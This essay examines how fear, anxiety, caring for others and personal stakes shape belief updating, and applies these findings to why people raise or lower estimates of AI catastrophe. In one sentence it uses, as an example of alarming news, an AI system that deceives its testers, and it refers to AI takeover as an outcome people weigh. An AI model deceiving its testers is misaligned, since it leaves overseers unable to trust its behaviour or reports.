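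The calm group's revisions followed good news more closely than bad news, as in the 2011 experiment. The threatened group showed no reliable difference. The threat hardly affected how people used good news, but it made them use bad news more consistently. Across both groups, people whose anxiety and skin conductance rose most followed bad news most closely, but cortisol showed no such relation. The two groups remembered the figures about equally well, so a better memory for alarming numbers doesn't explain the threat's effect.

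The dispute over which news counts as good matters less here than it did for the original task, because random assignment should give both groups about the same share of mislabelled news. Some doubt remains because the threatened people gave lower first estimates than the calm ones for events that then counted as good news, although the result held after an adjustment for this. A bigger worry is that the sample was only 35 people and the main analysis adjusted for six variables that the researchers chose by looking for differences in the same data. An unadjusted comparison of the two groups' bad-news scores gave the same answer.

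The second study measured people's existing anxiety instead of inducing it. Twenty-eight staff of a fire service in Colorado reported how anxious they felt, then did the task online between calls. The more anxious they were, the less they favoured good news (a correlation of −0.51). Anxious firefighters followed bad news more closely. There were also signs that they followed good news less closely, which had not happened in the laboratory.

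Firefighters who feel anxious on a given shift may differ from the others in many ways, so this correlation can't show that anxiety caused the difference. Being on duty also didn't remove the bias, since the firefighters still changed their estimates by about 9.5 points more, on average, after good news than after bad.

### Updating beliefs in lockdown

The COVID-19 pandemic kept people frightened for months, which no experimenter could do. *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* (Beron, Solovey and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 388 people in Buenos Aires in April 2020, about two and a half weeks into a strict national quarantine. They answered 24 questions about the virus, such as what percentage of cases needed intensive care, saw the true answer to each, and later answered the questions again. On a scale from 0 to 1, they revised their answers by 0.218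 after good news and 0.216 after bad. A mathematical model with a single learning rate fitted the answers better than one with separate rates for good and bad news.

This looks like a bias disappearing under threat, but Beron and colleagues had no comparison group from calmer times, so they can't show that the bias existed before the threat. The questions may also have left little room for bias. People closed about 93% of the gap between their first answer and the truth, far more than they do when they estimate their own risk of cancer. Someone who has just read how many days symptoms take to appear only has to remember the number. Beron and colleagues also say they counted any figure lower than expected as good news, but fewer available hospital beds, one of their own examples, would be bad news.

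People who felt more anxious that day showed as much of the bias as everyone else, which suggests that fear did not remove it. They did spend more time on news about the virus and considered that news more important. People who followed the news more gave higher first estimates, but they were no more accurate.

*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 people in France tested outside the pandemic (30 in October 2019 and 28 in June 2022) with 65 tested during it (34 in the first lockdown and 31 in May 2021). The Argentine study lacked this comparison. Participants judged the risk of 40 misfortunes in the usual way. The tilt towards good news was present in 2019, faded in both pandemic groups and was back by June 2022. The researchers also retested 28 members of the 2019 group during the first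 lockdown, and they too had lost the tilt. The result held when news was labelled good or bad according to what people had guessed about someone else's risk, which is the fairer method.

The bias faded in a different way than Garrett and colleagues had seen. People learned less from good news during the pandemic than outside it, and their response to bad news did not reliably change. They also reported more trust in the base rates, so distrust doesn't explain why they made less use of the reassuring ones.

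The main weakness is that Khalid and colleagues tested everyone outside the pandemic in a laboratory and everyone during it online. People may respond differently to a list of misfortunes at home, and statistics can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the pandemic when the two coincide completely. The retested people don't solve this problem, because they also moved from the laboratory to their homes. The researchers did not measure stress or anxiety either. Among the participants who later recalled how likely they had thought they were to die of COVID-19, those who recalled a higher risk had shown less bias, but such memories are poor evidence of how frightened they were.

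### Anxious people and depressed people

If a frightening situation changes how people learn, people who are anxious by temperament might learn differently all the time. Gagne, Agai and colleagues (2022), in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, tested this with 66 Berkeley students, using beliefs about popularity instead of danger. Each student wrote a profile for an imaginary technology internship and repeatedly chose which of two other students they would prefer as a teammate. Later, the students estimated the probability that they were in the more popular half. They then saw 20 real choices that other students had made about them, ten favourable and ten unfavourable, and gave a new estimate after each.

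On average, the students learned equally from both kinds of feedback. But students who scored higher on a measure specific to anxiety, which mostly reflected how much they worried, learned more from rejections. The correlation between this score and the tilt towards good news was −0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that tilt between students. The result also depends on a mathematical model of the students' answers. When Gagne and colleagues simply compared the students' estimates before and after all the feedback, the relation was only a trend, short of statistical significance.

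Depression had a different effect. Students with more symptoms specific to depression expected to be less popular from the start (−0.33), but they learned from feedback in the same way as everyone else. Students' expectations were almost unrelated to how often others had chosen them, and depressed students' expectations were no more accurate.

Some psychologists have claimed that depressed people judge themselves and their prospects more accurately than others do, an idea called depressive realism. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) pooled 75 studies with 7,305 people and found only a small effect, about 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed people were too positive on average, though less so than other people (0.14 against 0.29). The effect was larger in studies that had no objective standard for checking people's judgments. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no such standard, so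 a gloomy person's high estimate may seem realistic to people who already agree with it.

The Argentine results for temperament contradict the Berkeley ones. People generally prone to anxiety learned slightly more from good news than less anxious people did, but no more from bad news. Beron and colleagues estimate that, on a 100-point scale, the most anxious person in the sample would revise their estimate about 4 points further after good news than the least anxious. They suggest that anxious people expect the worst, so reassuring news brings them more relief.

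The two studies may not have measured the same thing. Beron and colleagues used a standard questionnaire about anxiety as a lasting trait. In the Berkeley data, scores on a version of that questionnaire mostly followed general distress, which was unrelated to how students learned, although worry in particular was related to it. So we can't predict which way Ruth would lean just from knowing that she is "an anxious person."

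### Can the results be reconciled?

One possible explanation is that fear makes people wishful only when the evidence is hard to read. That would fit the Engelmann experiments, where the bias was largest for the hardest patterns. Garrett and colleagues, by contrast, showed people printed percentages, which are hard to misread.

Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, used the same speech threat with uncertain evidence. Their 83 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged which of two factories they were in. One factory produced 60% televisions and the other 60% telephones. Participants won points when the computer put them in one factory and lost points when it put them in the other, whatever they answered. They also earned points for correct answers and could watch for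 as long as they liked.

Each television a participant sees multiplies the odds that she is in the television factory by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she should be 77% sure after seeing three more televisions than telephones, and 69% sure after seeing two more. Threatened participants concluded on weaker evidence than calm ones that they were in the factory that lost them points. In Globig and colleagues' model, this happens because bad evidence counted for relatively more as it came in.

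Like the Engelmann participants, these people were uncertain and had money at stake, yet fear moved them towards the unwelcome answer, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the conflict. It may still play a part, because these people could see each television clearly and were unsure only of the conclusion, whereas the Engelmann participants could be wrong about what they had seen.

A better explanation is that the two kinds of experiment made people afraid of different things. In the Engelmann experiments, people feared the outcome they were judging, so deciding that the pattern was harmless let them stop dreading the shock. People who dreaded giving a speech got no such relief from deciding that a burglary was unlikely. Garrett and colleagues think that alarm acts as a general warning of danger, so people take bad news of every kind more seriously. On this account, fear makes bad news more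 convincing in general but also makes the particular conclusion a person dreads harder to accept, and these two effects can work against each other.

Ruth is estimating the probability of the thing she fears. She is more like someone waiting for a shock than someone waiting to give a speech, so the experiments in which fear removed the bias may be less relevant to her. The Argentine study comes closest to her situation, because frightened people were judging facts about the thing that frightened them. Neither effect outweighed the other, but for the reasons above that study was a weak test. Engelmann and colleagues cite two other studies in which people with greater exposure to COVID-19 became more relaxed about catching it. But in one of them, people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop played down the risk to others rather than to themselves, which sounds more like an excuse than a response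 to fear.

Bottemanne, Morlaàs and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Coronavirus Epidemic Take Advantage of Human Optimism Bias?*, argue instead that playing down a risk helps people cope while the threat is remote and vague, and that they stop doing it when the danger becomes immediate. An AI catastrophe is remote and vague to most people, so on this view they would play it down. The account fits the pandemic results in France, but it does not easily explain the Engelmann experiments, in which people were wishful about a painful shock that could arrive within eight seconds.

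How long fear lasts may explain a smaller disagreement between the speech and lockdown findings. People made better use of bad news after a few minutes of dread, but less use of good news after weeks or months of the pandemic. *Aberrant insula activity to negative and reduced learning from positive feedback* (2026) links the persistence of negative beliefs in depression to weak learning from pleasant surprises, which resembles the lockdown pattern. Brief fear may therefore make people heed warnings, while prolonged fear may make them harder to reassure. This is a guess from a few small studies, and it doesn't fit neatly with the earlier finding by Garrett's group that depressed patients learned more from bad news.

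The effect of stress also seems to depend on whether the ordeal is still to come. In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect* (Czekalla, Stierand and colleagues, 2021), people went through a stressful social evaluation and then received feedback on their abilities. The stress raised cortisol and negative feelings, which were associated with more flattering revisions of people's beliefs about themselves. Garrett's participants, by contrast, were still waiting for their ordeal. People may take warnings seriously while they are on alert, then adopt beliefs that help them recover once the ordeal is over. The comparison is loose, because judging one's own ability after an embarrassing evaluation is different from judging the chance of a burglary.

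### When the alarm passes

If alarm affects how people learn, it matters when Ruth calmed down. The table returns to her safety test. Its first row assumes that, when calm, she revises her estimate by the same shares of the correct amount as Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants did. Each of the other rows changes one share to match the direction of a result about fear. The figures are only illustrative, since neither study measured these shares.

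| Ruth's state | Share for good news | Share for bad news | After a pass | After a failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 68% | 54% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| Briefly alarmed, as before the speech | 68% | 68% | 14.6% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| In a long crisis, as in lockdown | 54% | 54% | 15.7% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

In either frightened state, a mixed run of test results would on average leave Ruth's estimate at 20%. Once she was calm, the same mixture would lower it by about 0.7 points per test. Fear would have been holding her estimate up, and an ordinary preference for good news would now be bringing it down. A friend who noticed that the estimate began to fall when her fear ended might wrongly conclude that fear had made her wishful.

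Alarm might also raise an estimate too much. Results from the firefighters and the Berkeley students suggest that some anxious people learn more from bad news than from good. If Ruth did so in the months before January, making 68% of the correct revision after a failure but only 54% after a pass, her estimate would have risen by about 0.7 points per test without good reason. Alarm would then account for part of her 20%, and a later fall could be a correction. But calming down wouldn't correct her estimate unless she also reexamined the old evidence or saw new evidence that lowered it. If her estimate fell as soon as she felt better, without either of these, it was probably reflecting her feelings about AI directly, as the affect heuristic predicts.

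For the second look, Ruth could reread in June what she knew in January, leave out everything she has learned since, and estimate the risk from that evidence alone. An answer near 20% would mean that alarm had not inflated her estimate, so the fall needs another explanation. An answer near 12% would suggest that most of the fall came from her alarm passing. However, she would be calm when she reread the evidence, and in most of these experiments calm people are the ones who favour good news. A friend who was never frightened would have the same problem.

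None of these experiments were about AI. The participants judged things like burglaries and their own popularity, and most of them saw exact figures, but nobody can give Ruth exact figures for an AI catastrophe. People also tend to get new information about AI at the same time as they become alarmed about it. A demonstration in which a system deceives its testers, for example, frightens people and gives them a reason to raise their estimates, so a rise afterwards doesn't by itself show whether fear strengthened or suppressed wishful thinking.

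Garrett's method could separate the effect of general alarm from the effect of dreading the catastrophe itself. Experimenters could make one group dread giving a speech, frighten a second with a film about AI that contains nothing they didn't already know, and leave a third alone. All three groups would then read the same balanced set of safety results and estimate p(doom). If general alarm raises p(doom), the speech group should give higher estimates than the third group. If dread of the catastrophe itself also causes wishful thinking, the film group should give lower estimates than the speech group, even if both are equally anxious.

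## Does the bias reach dangers that everyone shares?

Nearly all the experiments on good and bad news are about misfortunes that happen to some people and not others, such as burglary, whereas human extinction would affect everyone. If people favour good news only when it is about themselves in particular, the experiments can't explain why Ruth's estimate fell from 20% to 12%.

### One's own risk and the average risk

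In their 2014 study, Garrett and Sharot gave 32 people the belief-update task but asked them to estimate the average person's risk as well as their own. Participants made both estimates for each of 80 misfortunes, before and after seeing the true average. They could still be biased about an average they had just read, because they could doubt the figure or forget it. When they tried to recall the averages at the end, they were off by about 14 points.

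People showed the bias about their own risk under both the original definition of good news and the fairer one, which compares the true average with people's guesses at it. Under the fairer definition, they also revised their estimates of the average more after good news, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Garrett and Sharot controlled for other differences between the good and bad news. The most important of these was that people tended to overestimate the average, so the true figure was good news for about 45 of the events and bad news for only about 31.

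This is weak evidence that people are unbiased about average risks. With only 32 people, a modest bias could easily fail to reach significance after several adjustments, and under the original definition the bias about average risks remained significant after them. More suggestively, participants favoured good news about themselves less when they had estimated the average person's risk first. People asked for their p(doom) estimate everyone's risk from the start, so they may show less of this bias.

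### Caring about other people

People may be unbiased about "the average person" because they don't much care what happens to that person. Kappes, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism*, tested this by asking about particular people's futures. In the first study, 68 people estimated the risk of misfortunes such as lost luggage for themselves and for a friend. They favoured good news over bad about as much for the friend as for themselves.

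Next, some participants read about a stranger described only as "a 35-year-old female American", and others saw the same description with a photograph and a name, such as Laura. In the larger of two such experiments, 70% of people favoured good news about the named stranger and 59% about the anonymous one. In another experiment, one stranger had offered all of his £20 to spare someone electric shocks, and another had offered £1.96. About 73% of participants favoured good news about the generous stranger, but only half, the share expected by chance, did so about the mean one.

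Kappes and colleagues labelled news as good or bad by comparing the average risk with a person's estimate for the friend or stranger, the method Shah's group criticised. If people think a kind stranger is safer than average, this method will mislabel more of the news about him. The researchers told participants that the two strangers were equally healthy and intelligent, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

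Other studies also find the bias in judgments about other people. Gagne and colleagues report that the Berkeley students who learned equally from praise and rejection of themselves favoured good news about another student. Dislike can reverse the bias, at least for pleasant events. In *Asymmetrical Update of Beliefs About Future Outcomes*, Dricu, Bührer and colleagues (2023) asked 133 Swiss students about the futures of a student, an elderly person and an alcoholic. For pleasant events, the students revised their estimates for the alcoholic more after bad news than after good.

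So the bias doesn't seem to require that people be in danger themselves, but it may require that they care about someone in particular who is. Surveys about AI usually ask about "the human species", which identifies no particular victim. Someone who thinks of her children when she answers may be more biased than someone who thinks of eight billion strangers, even if both are estimating the chance of the same event. Gowers was thinking about his grandson when he wrote about his own reluctance to face the danger.

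### Trust in good news about the world

The economist Michael Thaler ran the largest test of whether people favour good news about the world. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), he tested whether people distort their beliefs just because a belief is pleasant, when it doesn't flatter them or help them win arguments. He asked about five such subjects: survival from childhood leukaemia, infant mortality, other people's happiness, global poverty and deaths in war.

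Thaler measured how far people trusted a message, rather than how far they revised an estimate. The procedure had three steps:

1. A participant guesses the percentage of children with a certain leukaemia who survive for five years. She has to choose a figure that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and she earns more if she does this honestly.
2. A message tells her that the true answer is higher than her guess, or that it is lower. The message comes from one of two sources, which the computer picks at random. One always tells the truth and the other always lies.
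3. She states the probability that the message came from the truthful source, and again earns more for an honest answer.

Suppose she guesses 60%, and the message says that the true figure is higher. She thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below 60%. The truthful source says "higher" when the answer is above 60%, and the liar says it when the answer is below, so she should expect either source to say "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the message should not affect how much she trusts its source. If people trust "higher" more than "lower", they are favouring the answer they would like to be true. The method avoids the dispute over labels because the guess and the message are about the same number.

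In 5,692 ratings, 1,521 participants gave good news an average 57.5% chance of being true, and bad news 57.8%. With controls for the question and the person, ratings were 0.2 percentage points lower for good news, with a standard error of 0.7. This rules out a preference for good news much larger than one point.

The same method did detect motivated reasoning on other subjects. People trusted a message 5.3 points more when it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more when it said they had done better on the quiz than they thought. The absence of any effect for good news is therefore more than a failure to measure it.

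In six of the questions, news that was bad for the country could also help a person's party. A rise in the murder rate under President Obama, for example, is bad for the country but helps a Republican argue that Obama's policies failed. On these questions, people trusted a message about 5 points more if it suited their party, and whether the news was good or bad did not affect their trust.

Thaler also checked whether participants cared about the subjects. In a separate survey, 69% of respondents expected people to be happier on hearing good news of this kind. They were guessing at other people's feelings, so this is only indirect evidence that the good news pleased anyone. But another group was almost evenly split on which way people would bend the evidence, with 36% saying towards good news and 30% towards bad.

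A defender of the dread model could accept all of this. In the formula q = p − aL/c, the distortion depends on how much a person dreads the outcome. A participant has little to dread from a statistic about infant deaths in 2017, because those deaths are in the past and don't threaten her. The model therefore predicts almost no bias, which is what Thaler found. Extinction, however, would happen in the future and would kill her. His result therefore applies better to people who think of AI catastrophe as a sad fact about humanity than to people who dread dying in one.

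His figures suggest that a bias of this kind would change an estimate only slightly with each report. Suppose Ruth reads a reassuring report that would lower her estimate to 12% if it is genuine and leave it at 20% if it is not. If she gives it a 57% chance of being genuine, her estimate should fall to 15.4%. If she trusted it 5.3 percentage points more, as people do with news that suits their party, it would fall to 15.0%. The difference would become noticeable only after many such reports.

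### Climate change

Climate change is closer to AI than leukaemia statistics are, because it lies partly in the future and threatens the people who make the estimates. Kube, Huhn and Menzel adapted the belief-update task to this threat in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025). German participants estimated the likelihood of 20 harmful consequences of climate change, read the scientific projection for each, and then estimated again. Here too, the estimate and the projection refer to the same thing, so a participant's healthy habits can't make a worse-than-expected figure good news.

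In the first study, with 109 people, 43.1% revised more after good news and 48.2% more after bad news. The average difference could have been due to chance. In the second study, with 604 people, 47.2% revised more after good news and 32.7% more after bad news. That difference was statistically reliable but small, at 0.16 standard deviations. Like the first study, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found no average bias. Kube and colleagues suggest that the bias about climate change is real but too small for small samples to detect. Most of their participants were young, well-educated women, so the size of the bias may differ in other groups.

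The researchers also asked whether the bias affects what people do. At the start of the second study, participants answered 50 questions about behaviour such as saving energy, recycling and travel. Four weeks later, 407 of them answered again. People who had favoured good news reported slightly less green behaviour than others who had started at the same level. Someone whose bias was one standard deviation stronger scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower.

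This is the best evidence that selective updating about a shared danger does harm, but it's weak. The bias explained about 1% of the variation in later behaviour, the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and people reported their own behaviour. Kube and colleagues think that people who avoid bad news feel less urgency, but they didn't measure urgency. The first study found no link between bias and behaviour, although it used only seven questions, and people's answers to them correlated weakly with one another.

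Kappes and colleagues gave people a dollar and invited them to donate some of it to a cancer charity. Those who favoured good news about a stranger gave almost three times as much as those who favoured bad news. In that experiment, optimism may instead have been a sign of caring. So if Ruth's estimate fell because she couldn't bear the thought of other people dying, she might still work hard to protect them.

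Kube and colleagues tried to correct the bias with short videos. Some participants watched a film about the threat of climate change, some watched that film and another about what they could do, some learned about optimism bias, and the rest saw a scene from the football comedy *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across all groups combined, the preference for good news shrank over the session, but the size of the decrease did not differ reliably between groups.

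### "It won't be my job"

Job loss is the AI danger that people can most easily expect to escape. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete (Thubron, *Americans are using AI more, but fear of job losses is growing*). LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* reports two other polls, by Gallup and Fox News, that asked about the next five years.

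| Poll | Own job | Jobs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 21% of workers are concerned that AI may make it obsolete | 56% of adults expect fewer job opportunities |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 30% | 70% |
| Gallup, February 2026 (own job); Fox News, March 2026 (jobs in general) | 18% of workers think technology is likely to eliminate it | 60% of voters expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates |

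Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves. The pattern extends beyond the United States. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and found that most people did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, although people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it.

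The polls can't show that this is the unrealistic optimism Weinstein found among students, although it looks like it. Suppose everyone knows that AI will eliminate one job in five, but nobody knows which ones. Then everyone should expect fewer jobs, and nobody should say that her own job is likely to go, since the chance is only 20%. The gap would be as wide as possible without anyone being biased. To find a bias, pollsters would have to ask each worker for her own chance of losing her job and for the average worker's chance, then check whether the average answers to the two questions match.

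Workers may even be too worried about their own jobs. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 employed adults and puts job losses to AI so far at about 3% of workers. A survey of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, 3% is far below the share of workers who worry about technology making their jobs obsolete, which *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) puts at 27% in an August 2026 Gallup poll. But workers can reasonably worry that future job losses will be worse than recent ones.

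Whether or not workers are biased, job loss gives them a way to be optimistic that extinction does not:

own risk = average risk × own risk relative to the average

A dentist who thinks AI will eliminate 20% of jobs can put her own risk at 5% if she believes dentists are a quarter as exposed as the average worker. To feel safer, she can exaggerate how safe dentists are without changing the 20%. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk equals the average risk, and wishful thinking has to lower the estimate of the average risk itself. Garrett and Sharot found a weaker bias for average risks than for personal ones, and Thaler found no bias for average risks.

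The factor can differ from 1 for disasters that some people survive. Many definitions of AI catastrophe include a permanent loss of human control, and a person might imagine herself living comfortably through that. An 80-year-old also faces less personal risk from a catastrophe in 2070 than a child does, because she is unlikely to be alive then, though she may fear for her grandchildren.

### How a personal stake could enter anyway

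Beliefs about jobs and beliefs about extinction both depend on how capable AI will become. Suppose a translator thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will become far more capable, and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe if it does, so her estimate of catastrophe is 20%. She is afraid for her job, so she persuades herself that AI is mostly hype and lowers the 60% to 36%. Her estimate of catastrophe falls to 12%, even though she only wanted to worry less about her job.

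More Americans now have a personal reason to wish that AI would stall. The share of American workers who fear for their own jobs rose in both the Quinnipiac and the Gallup polls, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. These fears could also make people dislike AI and so raise their estimates of catastrophe, if the affect heuristic extends to probabilities. The polls can't show which effect is stronger.

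The economists' experiments with known odds suggested that selective updating mostly protects people's self-image, and Thaler's results suggest it also protects party loyalty. Neither is at stake in most people's p(doom), but engineers and campaigners may be exceptions. If they treat reports about AI as Thaler's participants treated news about their quiz scores and their party, engineers will put too much trust in reassuring reports and campaigners in alarming ones. Ruth had no public position on AI in January, so her self-image and loyalties were barely at stake until she joined the campaign in April.

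Political loyalty could work in the same way if the parties came to disagree about how dangerous AI is. Supporters of the party that called the danger exaggerated would tend to lower their estimates, and supporters of the other would tend to raise them. In Thaler's data, nearly all the political bias came from people whose first guess already leaned towards their party (7.5 points, against 0.4 for the others), so the two sides would probably drift apart. The national average might hardly move, so a researcher who looked only at the average could miss the bias.

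## How often lowered AI estimates follow new evidence

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people lower their estimates of AI catastrophe because they have learned something. To make one, a researcher would have to question the same people repeatedly, note every fall, and find out what each person had learned in between. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the paper on the Harvard talk, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares write that there has been "comparatively little work" on how people revise their views of AI risk when they hear the arguments. The closest record comes from a 2023 project in which 22 people estimated the risk, argued about it for eight weeks, estimated it again, and in most cases explained why their number had changed.

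### Ten people who lowered their estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who thought a catastrophe very unlikely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the concerned group as AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The sceptics were two subject experts and nine "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute's journal article on the project is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

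Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Ten of the 22 people finished lower than they had started:

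| Group | First estimate | Last estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without making humans extinct |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Public concern had made a slowdown or coordination more likely |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than this person thought |
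| Concerned | 21% | 18% | The EU and the US now seemed somewhat likely to regulate AI |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Sceptic | 3% | 2% | Restrictions on open-source work looked likely to stall the technology |
| Sceptic | 1.5% | 1% | To match the person's own calculations on another question |
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | The first estimate had been too high out of caution |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | None |

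Five of the ten cited something they had learned. Four of those five cited the political or public response to AI, which was changing quickly that spring because GPT-4 had just come out. The person who went from 21% to 18% is a borderline case, because they also admitted leaving regulation out of their first estimate, though they could have considered it then.

Three others had reconsidered what they already knew. The sceptic who went from 0.2% to 0.1% had worked through a series of questions by Carlsmith and got an answer about a hundred times lower than their original estimate, so halving the estimate seems cautious.

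The person who went from 65% to 55% may not have become more hopeful. They now gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that leaves some humans alive, which the project did not count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe could have made the same revision and stayed at 65%.

The five sceptics who raised their estimates gave reasons of the same mixed kind. One had come to worry about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior. Another wrote that 77 years is a very long time to forecast. A third thought AI might become too useful for people to restrict it. A fourth had noticed that the definition covered slow collapses as well as sudden extinction, and went up to 0.3% before coming back to 0.2%. (A sixth sceptic's estimate also rose, but only because they had mistyped the first one.)

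The fifth sceptic had told another participant that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing the sceptic's forecast, almost certainly upward. The sceptic then realised that their present forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten without any new evidence. This follows conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a forecast should already reflect the changes one expects to make to it. They later multiplied the forecast by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

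### Whether the reasons explain the falls

The reasons people gave for lowering their estimates don't prove what caused the change. The project asked for written explanations, so someone whose estimate fell from relief or weariness would still have looked for a respectable argument and, on Kunda's account, would have believed it. The public response to AI gave safety researchers evidence that the world might cope, but it was also gratifying, since many of them had presumably wanted that kind of attention for years.

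The size of a drop in someone's estimate gives some indication of whether their reason for it is adequate. By Bayes' rule, a drop from 25% to 20% requires evidence about 1.3 times as likely if AI ends well as if it ends in catastrophe, and a drop from 21% to 18% requires evidence about 1.2 times as likely. Growing interest from governments could easily be evidence of that strength. The person who went from 25% to 20% also correctly compared the response with what they had expected, writing that it had exceeded their "fairly high" expectations. A response they had fully expected shouldn't have changed their estimate.

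One participant lowered their estimate of AI catastrophe from 60% to 30%, which requires evidence 3.5 times as likely if AI ends well as if it ends in catastrophe. They mentioned a change in public opinion that had recently culminated in a statement by most of the leading figures in AI. Such a statement doesn't seem that much less likely in a world heading for catastrophe, since leading figures might well warn of the danger in either case. The participant said the news had "partially driven" the revision, so part of the drop is unexplained, and they may have had other good reasons that they didn't write down.

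Five concerned participants, including two at 30%, gave the same estimate at the end as at the beginning, though they lived through the same two months as the participants who lowered theirs. The news evidently didn't force a careful person to lower her estimate. But these five may have already expected the response, or may not have bothered to revisit the question, so their unchanged estimates don't show that the others were thinking wishfully.

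Some of these estimates also changed in response to other people's opinions. The sceptic who ended at 0.02% had gone lower, then doubled the figure because most participants were above it, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which developments before 2030 would be most informative to participants about the danger. For the sceptics, it was a change of mind among superforecasters. For the concerned group, a change of mind among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, came second.

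Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell how many lowered estimates follow new evidence. If one respected researcher lowers her estimate because she is tired of being afraid, and five colleagues lower theirs because she did, all five can honestly say they learned something, even though none of the six changes followed new evidence about AI.

### An hour with a frightening argument

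The Harvard event in March 2026 shows how people respond immediately after hearing the case for catastrophe. The speaker, Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so Soares co-wrote a study of his own effect on the audience.

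They could match the answers of 89 people who completed the survey before and after the event. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher estimate, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The results depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Had heard of the arguments | People | Rose | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
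| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing before, and gave a higher estimate afterwards.

Nobody asked the six people why they lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections, such as the possibility that today's language models understand human values better than older designs because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend among experts weak.

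If a frightening argument quickly drove people to reassure themselves, we would expect some newcomers to leave with lower estimates than they came with. None of the 16 people who had heard little or nothing did. This counts against reassurance within an evening, but not against the slower kind in PauseAI's account of people explaining the danger away or in Ruth's five months of gradually feeling better. Some people may also have felt that they ought to report more concern after listening to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. A second survey a month later would have been more informative.

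The survey also measured falls imprecisely. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 20–40%, and the analysis used the middle of each range. Ruth's fall from 20% to 12% would have counted as no change if she had ticked 5–20% both times, but as a fall of 17.5 points if she had ticked 20–40% first and 5–20% second.

The average rise of six points is itself a little suspicious. The book's title told the audience which way Soares would argue, so anyone who expected a good case should have allowed for it beforehand. The rise implies that either he was more convincing than people expected or they had not allowed for a case they knew was coming. An audience can update predictably when it is frightened as well as when it is relieved.

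### Larger surveys

Larger groups have given estimates of AI risk, but counting how often estimates fall requires the same people to answer the same question at least twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes close to this. From June to October, experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and the institute paid them for persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

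Some participants gave mundane explanations in the discussion below the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Many participants may hardly have taken in the other side's evidence, so the tournament doesn't show that people are immune to evidence about AI. It does suggest that people with settled views tend to keep their estimates about the same, and that ordinary argument is unlikely to produce an eight-point fall in five months like Ruth's.

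Dropouts also make it hard to use the tournament to track how people revised their estimates. A reader put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to stay, the experts' median would have risen even if nobody had become more worried.

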